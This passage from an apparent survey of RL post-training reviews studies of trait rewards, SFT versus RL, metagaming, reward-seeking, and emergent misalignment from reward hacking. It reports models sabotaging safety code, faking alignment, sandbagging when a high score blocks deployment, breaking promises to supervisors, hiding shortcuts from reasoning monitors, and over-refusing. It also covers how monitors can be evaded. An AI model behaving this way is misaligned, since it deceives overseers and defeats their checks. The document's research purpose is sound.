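The trait conversations changed both the training prompts and the reward, so any improvement could have come from the realistic dilemmas alone. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a control with the same conversations, again making up 5% of the data, but rewarded generic helpfulness and instruction following. They compared the runs on ten representative evaluations.

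| Run | Conversations in the 5% | Reward in the 5% | Significant gains over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Standard RL data | Standard | – |
| Control | Trait conversations | Generic helpfulness | 0 of 10 |
| Trait training | Trait conversations | Trait rubrics | 7 of 10 |

The control used the same prompts as the trait run, but its results were far from significant. This is good evidence that the reward caused the gains.

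The result also fits the earlier formula, in which RL consistently strengthens or weakens a trait only if answers with the trait earn a different average reward from answers without it. A grader that scores only helpfulness may give a confident overstatement the same score as a careful answer, leaving almost no difference in average reward.

The control run also helps address a weakness in the main comparison. The paper's error bars cover variation between test samples, not between repeated training runs, so an unlucky baseline could have made the trait-trained model look better on many tests at once. One possible sign of this is that the trait-trained model scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 23.4% for the baseline, which is a surprisingly large gain from training on conversations about fairness and truthfulness. But the control run performed about as well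 as the baseline, and all three runs with trait rewards did better. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, though it may have affected its size.

Five of the control's ten evaluations are about health or mental health, and none measures reward hacking or scheming, so the paper doesn't show that the trait reward caused the improvements on those two behaviors. The trait rubrics were also specific to each conversation, while the control's reward was generic, so some of the difference in results may come from how precise the reward was.

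The paper's largest gap is the lack of an SFT run on the same material. The researchers could have used the rubrics to pick the best of several answers to each conversation, then run SFT on those. The study therefore shows that RL can improve a model's traits when the reward targets them, but not that RL does it better than SFT. Anthropic's SFT on "difficult advice" also improved behaviour in very different situations, but with other models and tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a few steps of SFT may bring out a persona only shallowly, while RL entrenches it.

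### SFT and RL on the same dilemmas

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, made the missing comparison with a different model and different data. They gave Qwen 3.6-27B a document, adapted partly from Claude's constitution, that described how it should behave. The model used it to write about 14,000 prompts containing ethical dilemmas, in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. The model also wrote the rubrics and graded its own answers.

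For SFT, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt with the document in its context. The researchers discarded any that broke the document's principles and trained on the remaining answer that scored highest on the rubric. For RL, the reward was the rubric score multiplied by a score for following the document. Both methods started from the same model and went through the prompts once.

| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
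|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out harmful requests as an agent (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Blackmail and similar acts (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Power-seeking (lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| Keeping to the truth when a user objects | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.2 |
| Following instructions | 91.5 | 92.1 | 88.4 |

SFT matched or beat RL on all four tests of behaviour. It reduced science performance slightly more than RL did, while RL reduced instruction following more. SFT may have had an advantage because the model had access to the document while generating the answers it was later trained on. SFT also depended on the reward, because the same grader chose its training examples. The experiment suggests that using a reward for the traits to select SFT examples can work as well as using it for RL, but it doesn't show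 that a developer can do without the reward.

*SIGMA* also suggests that the precision of a reward matters. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only compliance with the general document, the score for carrying out harmful requests worsened from 22.6 to 26.7. Rewarding only the specific rubrics lowered it to 16.1 but did little to reduce blackmail. Combining the two rewards reduced both problems. OpenAI's control might have had more effect if it had used a detailed rubric for helpfulness in each conversation.

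### How much of the improvement is refusal

A model can avoid a lot of bad behaviour by refusing requests. In OpenAI's study, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals rose most on a test of emotional reliance on the model, from 7% to 40%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked only at prompts that neither model had refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that refusals don't explain the broader improvement.

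That average depends heavily on which evaluations it includes. Seven of the 20 measure traits the model was trained on, and those show by far the most consistent gains. For the other 13, the average is about 0.06, and results vary widely.

| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Gain where neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
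| Harmful mental-health answers | 2.4% | 3.3% | +0.089 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +0.078 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

More refusals can't explain the improvement in reward hacking, since the trained model refused those tasks less often. But the gains on scheming and deception in reasoning almost disappear when refusals are excluded. Refusing may well be the right response to some of these prompts, and excluding refusals removes cases where the trained model avoided something the old one did. Still, the trained model improved on these two tests mostly by declining, which matters to a developer who wants an agent to finish a task honestly.

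The extra caution doesn't seem to have made misbehaviour harder to catch. In three further tests, a second model that read the trained model's reasoning caught misbehaviour at least as well after trait training as after ordinary RL. One of these tests also used impossible coding tasks, on which the trait-trained model misbehaved about as often as the baseline, just under half the time. The size of the improvement in reward hacking evidently depends on how researchers measure it.

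### Resistance to harmful prompts

Good default behaviour is less useful if a prompt can easily override it. Jagadeesh and colleagues began conversations with instructions telling the model to adopt a persona. One persona gave misleading medical guidance, one gave harmful answers about mental health, and one was a careful medical adviser. The table shows average scores across five health and mental-health evaluations.

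| Persona in the prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Misleading medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Harmful on mental health | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The misleading adviser lowered the baseline's score by 0.25 points and the trait-trained model's by 0.12. The careful adviser raised both scores by about 0.09, so the training hadn't made the model ignore personas in general. Both models had received the same amount of RL, so the difference comes from the trait data and its reward.

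OpenAI's shorter account of the study concludes that the model became harder to steer towards harmful advice, deception and reward hacking, an effect Jagadeesh and colleagues call selective persistence. This conclusion goes beyond the paper's persona experiments, which cover only health and mental health.

### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

Someone with access to a model's weights or a fine-tuning service can also train the good behaviour away. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell.

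| Evaluation | Model before any RL | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the other model, so it hadn't simply resisted the training. But the rest of its behaviour worsened much less.

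This comparison can't show that trait rewards were responsible. In the main experiment, the two models differed only in 5% of their RL data. Here one model had a full RL run and the other had none, so the difference could come from the trait conversations, the 95% of ordinary RL data, or both. RL in general may make a model's existing behaviour harder to change. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to put the ordinary RL baseline through the same harmful fine-tuning. They acknowledge that their results don't settle the question.

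The researchers warn that entrenching a persona could lock in an undesirable one. If RL on flawed rewards had the same effect, the resulting flaws might be just as hard to fix later.

### A replication with open models

OpenAI didn't release its training data or environments. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026), Samyani and Jozdien tried to reproduce the main results with open models and their own synthetic conversations. Their ordinary RL data came from open environments with verifiable rewards.

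The attempt succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Training improved the traits even in domains that the model hadn't trained on. The gains carried over to alignment benchmarks, and the model became more robust to harmful personas. The run was small, with 100 steps of 16 answers to each of 32 prompts (about 51,000 answers in total), and it trained only a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

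Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results on the other models they tried, including Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for these models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

Both explanations are plausible. If a dilemma is so easy for a model that all 16 answers earn the same score, the model learns nothing from it. According to the earlier formula, RL also changes a trait only slowly once most answers show it.

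If that is the reason, harder conversations should bring the effect back in newer models. Otherwise, OpenAI's result may depend on something about its model or data that outsiders can't see. Samyani and Jozdien have published their code, data and model checkpoints, so other researchers can test this and also run SFT on the same conversations.

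## Behaviour that reward produces without being intended

RL can also strengthen traits that nobody decided to reward. A trait may raise the score itself, as flattery did in a version of GPT-4o whose reward counted users' approval. It may also accompany another trait that raises the score. Alice's refusals spread this way in the two-character experiment because Alice, who refused under label B, also answered correctly under label A. Or RL may strengthen a trait because it was already common when training began, like the more frequent of two equally rewarded ways of thinking in Geodesic's toy model.

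A developer who watches only the reward will miss these unintended behaviours. The best-studied one is attention to the grader, the program or model that scores the answers. This attention grew while OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3. In an Anthropic experiment, a model that learned to cheat the grader on coding tasks went on to sabotage and deceive in other settings.

### Traits that travel with success

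Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact formula for how a trait changes in one training step. Give every answer a trait score s, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let T be the average of s over the model's answers, and let ω be an answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs],

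where E is an average over the model's answers before the step, and the covariance Cov(ω, s) is the average of ω · s minus the average of ω times the average of s.

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait gain more probability than answers without it. The other term covers changes in the same answer's score between versions of the model. These can happen if the trait is a pattern in the model's activations. If the trait is in the text, as flattery is, the score is the same whichever version wrote the answer, so Δs is zero. Biologists call the formula the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average in a population.

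Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that come with a hint from the user. It follows the hint 20% of the time and otherwise works out the answer itself. The hints are right 90% of the time, but the answers it works out are right only 60% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is 0.66. One training step multiplies each answer's probability by 1 plus half its advantage.

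| Answer | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint, correct | 0.18 | 1.17 | 0.211 |
| Follows the hint, wrong | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.013 |
| Works it out, correct | 0.48 | 1.17 | 0.562 |
| Works it out, wrong | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.214 |

The average of ω · s is 0.224, the average of ω is 1 and the average of s is 0.2, so the covariance is 0.024. The model now follows the hint 22.4% of the time, up from 20%, although the reward never depended on following it. If both success rates stayed the same, ten such steps would raise the rate above 50%. If the hints had been right only 30% of the time, the same step would have lowered the rate by 2.4 percentage points.

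Soubki and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a small Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained separate copies with hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and rewarded only correct answers. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and checked how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it. The changes they calculated from the covariance closely matched those they measured in fresh answers.

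This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Price equation holds for any change in probabilities, whatever caused it. The experiment mainly shows that a sample of answers is enough to estimate the covariance accurately. Calculating ω also requires the model from after the step, so the equation can only explain a change once it has happened.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) attempts to forecast how RL will change the length of answers. It uses only the model from before RL to calculate how the first small step towards higher reward would change the average logarithm of answer length. The calculation gave the right direction for early training in all three settings tested. This is promising but weak evidence, because guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

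The Price equation also doesn't show why answers with a trait gained probability, because a higher reward for those answers and a higher starting probability both show up in ω. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework meant to identify the causes by measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The paper reports that TSD held up across RL pipelines and models. The researchers want to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can remove them. The remedy depends on the cause. In the arithmetic example, a developer could make the hints in training less reliable, but this would do nothing about a trait that spread because the starting model already favoured it.

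### More reasoning about the grader

Working out what the grader will check can raise the score on almost any task, so a varied RL run may reinforce this habit thousands of times in different settings. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI looked for the habit in the part of o3's RL run that trained the model's abilities, which came before any safety training.

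OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the scenario in the prompt. The word comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Reasoning can count as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the grader or hasn't decided whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. In one case, a model was asked to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately, and it considered whether a hidden evaluation would compare the copy with the original answers.

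The model wrote that it was being tested for alignment in 2% of alignment-test samples at the start of this part of the run and in 20.6% by the end, although the RL included no alignment tasks. On ability tests, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

In a test of whether the model would falsify safety logs, metagaming steadily increased while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. The model also searched its environment for a grading program more often as training went on.

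In one test, the model is told that a high score on a set of questions will stop its developers from deploying it. Reasoning about being evaluated increased a lot over the run in this version, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment. In the first version, the model had a reason to underperform, and thinking about the evaluation was relevant to deciding whether to do so.

Metagaming did not reliably make behaviour worse. In the test with the safety board, the rate of misaligned actions went up and down during RL and ended close to where it started. But OpenAI worries that a model that behaves well because it expects someone to check will behave differently when it thinks nobody will check.

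The effects of later safety training varied widely between tests. On an impossible coding task, the share of samples with metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of this RL stage and the released o3. On the log test, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On the test that rewards underperforming, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

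The result on the log test may mean either that the model stopped thinking about the grader or that it stopped writing about it. OpenAI is working on ways to determine which is true. Metagaming in the written reasoning is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic and about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's own coding work.

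### Behaviour that follows the grader

A model may write about the grader and then ignore it, or act on a guess about the grader without writing it down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore measures reward-seeking through behaviour. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards.

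Usually the grader rewards what the developer wants, so a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave alike. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader and users had opposite preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set described a model acting on either preference, so there was no such behaviour to imitate.

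Both copies then did coding tasks in which the prompt mentioned no such preferences. If R is the share of programs that use list comprehensions, the measure is

ln( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − ln( R₂ / (1 − R₂) ),

where R₁ comes from the copy whose grader prefers comprehensions and R₂ from the copy whose grader prefers loops. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader against the users. The researchers repeated this for two other matters of style, quotation marks and error handling. They also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented EU law, and compared these other authorities with one another.

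The documents need to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences. In early trials they described only one authority's preference, and models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A model that learned only that the grader likes comprehensions might write them because it assumed users like them too.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the user-pleasing version, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the measure, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training shifted it towards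 users.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from the same part of o3's training that OpenAI had examined for metagaming, using 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint and 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, the grader's preferences influenced the models more at the late checkpoints than at the early ones, whether those preferences conflicted with users, leadership or the law. The measure changed much less when the grader wasn't involved, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks and on one of the agentic tests, but results were mixed on two other sets.

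Preferences about quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then turns out to need the tool to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

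| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise without any documents. Documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task therefore changed little, while documents saying that it rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. The early checkpoint also broke its promise far more often before reading any documents. So the results show that the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward, not that further RL made it less honest by default. A test of whether the model would falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

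Training that rewards cheating has a similar effect. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, had used RL to train two models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on short Python tasks and found that the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that specific behaviour.

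Højmark and colleagues measured a rise in reward-seeking during only one ordinary RL run, although OpenAI has seen written metagaming increase in more recent runs too. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, using public checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and found no such rise. Olmo may have had too little RL, or the wrong kind, to produce it. The method can also miss reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set of documents.

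Other companies' models do show signs of attention to the grader, though. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training, and that suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests the model was using the representation to score well.

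### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied what happens when a model cheats its grader. They took a pretrained model and taught it ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it further on documents that described the tricks or by describing them in the prompt. One trick makes a program exit with a success signal before any test can fail. They then ran RL on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to such tricks.

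The model soon learned to cheat, unsurprisingly, since the documents had described the tricks and the reward favoured them. But it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks, in ways nobody had trained it to. When MacDiarmid and colleagues asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its reasoning showed it pretending to be aligned. It also cooperated with malicious users.

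This is also emergent misalignment, but here the model wrote the bad examples itself, and an ordinary reward for passing tests reinforced them. In the insecure-code experiment, researchers wrote the examples and used SFT. The persona account applies to both cases, because an assistant that cheats on its work, knowing that its developers don't want it to, is probably untrustworthy in other ways.

Ordinary safety training with RLHF only partly solved the problem. It used chat prompts, and afterwards the model behaved well in chats but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. This could mislead a developer who tests a model mainly by talking to it. Three other remedies were effective:

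- The researchers could prevent the cheating, for example by penalising it when they detected it.
- They could make the safety training more varied, so that it also covered situations unlike chats.
- They could use inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable. The model cheated in more than 99% of rollouts, but its misalignment in other settings fell by 75% to 90%.

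Inoculation leaves the cheating itself in place, and the earlier experiments with insecure code showed that it isn't complete protection against wider misalignment either.

The o3 run did not produce this kind of misalignment. OpenAI ran some of the same tests on o3, found no misaligned answers or reasoning, and never saw it adopt a villainous persona. The model did take misaligned actions in many scenarios, but it was hard to tell why from its reasoning. One likely explanation for the difference is that successful cheating stayed very rare in o3's training environments, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their model the tricks and chose environments where those tricks worked. Their experiment shows what can follow if cheating becomes common, but not how often that happens in normal training.

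### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

The effect of penalising cheating depends on what the penalty detects. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

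Penalizing a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can unintentionally reward it for hiding the shortcut. Suppose that honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, the shortcut earns 1, and the penalty subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut. Taking the shortcut and mentioning it now earns 0.5, which is less than honest work, so RL makes this behaviour rarer. Taking the shortcut without mentioning it still earns 1, which is 0.5 more than mentioning it and the highest reward available.

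During this run, more of the model's shortcuts no longer showed in its reasoning, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working well. Google uses the run to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI similarly warns that training against metagaming could just teach a model to avoid detection.

Penalties on actions have the same weakness if the detector misses some of those actions. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that a monitor that works early in training may later stop detecting hacks, because RL reinforces the ones the monitor misses. Their method, GRAFT, lets the model learn from a detected hack instead of penalising it, but confines the resulting changes to a separate set of parameters, which developers delete after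 training.

Deleting the separate parameters also prevented hacks that the monitors couldn't detect. This is possibly because those parameters had learned to hack in general, which reduced the training pressure on the rest of the network to do so. In this respect GRAFT resembles inoculation prompting, but it uses removable parameters instead of a removable instruction. Hu and colleagues have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

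### Better rewards and better starting points

Developers can sometimes change the reward so that it no longer favours the unwanted behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They then rewarded it for identifying a behaviour that they had planted, and it learned to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

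They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. This proved more robust, perhaps because exaggerating does little to help a report when the judge can compare it with a sounder one. They also had to include models that had nothing wrong with them, since otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. With these models making up half of the training, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it scored above 99 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms.

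OpenAI's trait training is also evidence that rewards can limit these effects, since rewarding traits such as truthfulness in conversations about health made the model cheat less on coding tasks.

The evidence is more mixed on whether the data used before RL has lasting benefits. The benefits of Anthropic's better SFT data lasted through RL that rewarded harmless behaviour, but OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AIs gave no consistent benefit in tests with agents after RL for reasoning. Geodesic focuses its research on the state of a model just before heavy RL, on the theory that this state determines which behaviours RL will amplify. In its toy model, however, when cheating earned more than honest work, a good starting state delayed cheating but did not prevent it.

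The replicator equation gives a rough estimate of how long better starting data might delay cheating. If cheating gets 0.2 more reward than honest work, the log odds of cheating rise by 0.2 per unit of training. A model that starts by cheating 2% of the time reaches 50% after about 19 units. Better data might cut the starting rate a hundredfold, to 0.02%, but the model would still reach 50% after about 43 units. Giving cheating and honest work equal reward would stop the rise. In practice, better starting data can work better than this estimate suggests, because training runs are finite and a model may never sample a sufficiently rare cheat.

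Neither remedy necessarily removes reward-seeking. Even if the grader rewards exactly what developers want, a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns the same full reward as a model that aims to do what the developers want, so the reward doesn't favour either. Højmark and colleagues therefore suggest repeating their measurement throughout an RL run. A sudden rise in the grader's influence on the model could be an early sign that the grader is rewarding something its developers didn't intend, though nobody has yet tested the method as a warning system.

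## Turning the results of reinforcement learning into training data

Behaviour that RL strengthens, intended or not, can pass to later models, because developers sample rollouts from an RL-trained model, keep the good ones and train another model on them. Many developers in 2026 build their finished models largely this way, which makes it hard to tell which abilities come from RL and which from SFT.

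### Keeping the best rollouts

In the basic cycle, developers run RL until a model solves a good share of its problems, then apply rejection sampling to its answers on a larger set of prompts. They train a model on the answers they keep, and often put that model through another round of RL.

The SFT can start from a fresh copy of the pretrained model, so only text passes from one round to the next. DeepSeek did this in R1's second round of SFT, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The RL-trained model before this step solved 30.4% of the hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The model after this step solved 33.2%, and the finished R1 solved 34.4%. Scores on medium problems hardly changed. In programming, at least, the text was enough to carry over the first RL run's gains.

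*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents that act in the physical world, uses RL results as training data because RL improves reasoning but is an expensive way to scale it up. The developers had a large pool of questions with answers but no reasoning. They sampled four reasoned solutions to each question from an RL-trained model, kept those that passed the same check as in RL, and retrained from the pretraining checkpoint before a second RL stage.

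Rejection sampling keeps the answers that pass a check, and most of these come from easy prompts. In *Is it RL or Data?*, 34 of the 100 prompts in the mixed set were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept. RL's lead over rejection sampling on the mixed set came mostly from these hard prompts. All the sampled answers came from a model that had not yet been trained with RL. A model trained with RL solves more of the hard prompts, so it should produce a better dataset.

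Developers can correct some of the imbalance by hand. To build an agent that operates phones, computers and websites, *MintAct* (2026) trained one RL specialist per domain and used a judge model to filter the specialists' rollouts. This left about 37,800 successful rollouts for phones and only 7,000 for websites, so *MintAct* gave each domain an equal share of the SFT mixture.

Discarding a failed rollout is also wasteful when an agent has done hours of mostly correct work. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) used a second model to mark the wrong steps in failed attempts to fix software. Training skipped those steps but left them in the context, so the agent could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. Training only on successful attempts improved the share of issues fixed by 2.4%. Including the failed attempts, with their wrong steps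 skipped, improved it by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

### Distillation against RL

In January 2025, DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model does better with RL or by copying a larger model that has already been through RL. It trained two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. One went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming and science, while the other had only SFT on the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had compiled for R1.

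| Test | RL on the 32B model | SFT on R1's data |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

DeepSeek concluded that distillation gives small models excellent results, whereas RL on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still do worse. It added that exceeding human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

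The experiment compared having a small model discover a way of reasoning through RL with teaching it one through SFT on R1's answers. Those answers were themselves the product of RL on a much larger model, so this was not a general comparison of SFT and RL. The experiment also did not test RL after distillation, which DeepSeek expected to improve the small models substantially.

Developers have since combined RL with training on other models' answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model of the same name that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token. After SFT on other models' answers, several stages of RL and a stage of distillation, the model scored 92.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 75% for R1.

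The purpose of distillation has changed too. DeepSeek distilled R1 to make smaller models that were cheap to run. By 2026, several developers were using distillation to make their main models, often with teachers the same size as the student. The student now usually generates the training text itself.

### Grading every token

SFT on a teacher's answers gives the student no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the text:

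1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, as in RL.
2. The training program runs the teacher over that answer and records the teacher's probabilities for the next token at each position. This takes a single pass, because the text already exists.
3. The program compares the two models' probabilities at each position.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the student writes new answers.

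The third step usually applies the KL divergence to the next token. With π(v) as the student's probability for token v and T(v) as the teacher's, it is

KL(π ‖ T) = Σ π(v) · ln( π(v) / T(v) ), summed over all tokens v.

This is called the reverse KL divergence, because SFT on the teacher's text minimises KL(T ‖ π) instead.

Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the method with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treats it as pure arithmetic. Suppose the student has written "The ice cubes in the pan will" and has two possible next tokens. The probabilities here are invented.

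| Next token | Student | Teacher | ln(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "remain" | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.08 |
| "melt" | 0.2 | 0.9 | +1.50 |

The divergence is 0.8 × 2.08 − 0.2 × 1.50, or about 1.36 nats. In the small softmax model from earlier, one step at step size 1 lowers the logit of "remain" by 0.57 and raises the logit of "melt" by the same amount. This raises the probability of "melt" from 20% to 44% and reduces the divergence to 0.65 nats.

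Many implementations evaluate only the token that the student wrote. They use the last column of the table as the advantage in an ordinary RL step, so "remain" gets −2.08 even if the finished answer is right. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this shortcut saves resources but makes the gradient noisy and training often unstable. DeepSeek therefore compares the full distributions over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

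In the lab's real example, the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost none, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

On-policy distillation, like RL, depends on coverage. If the student in the example had given "melt" a probability of 0.001, the first step would have raised that token's logit by only 0.009, whereas SFT on the teacher's text would have raised it by 0.899.

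The reverse divergence can also make the student's answers less varied, because it penalises a student heavily for writing what the teacher wouldn't and only lightly for omitting something the teacher would write. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* adds the forward divergence at points where the teacher is uncertain. On six sets of mathematics problems, this raised pass@8 by 1.4 to 5.1 points in three small models, and the largest model gained the most.

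### What it costs

The method became popular through figures from the Qwen team, which Thinking Machines Lab quoted in October 2025. The team started with a model already trained with SFT on a teacher's answers, then tried both methods.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
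| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought a Qwen3 base model with 8 billion parameters to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation took it to 70%. The lab extrapolates that SFT alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. On-policy distillation used about one-ninth as much compute as that if the SFT data already existed, and about one-thirtieth as much if the teacher model had to generate the data.

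None of these figures includes the computing used to train the teacher, which can far exceed the computing used for distillation. In its cleanest experiment, the lab trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with perhaps 50 to 100 times less computing. The lab's interpretation is that RL uses most of its computing to search for a good strategy, which a student can then learn quickly. Distillation can't replace that search, but it saves developers from repeating it for every model.

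Yang and colleagues found a smaller advantage for distillation in a strong model that had less room to improve. On the AIME 2025 mathematics test, RL raised the model's score from 89.9% to 91.0% in 25 steps, while distillation reached 92.0% within 30. The difference was clearer on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts for which an AI judges the responses.

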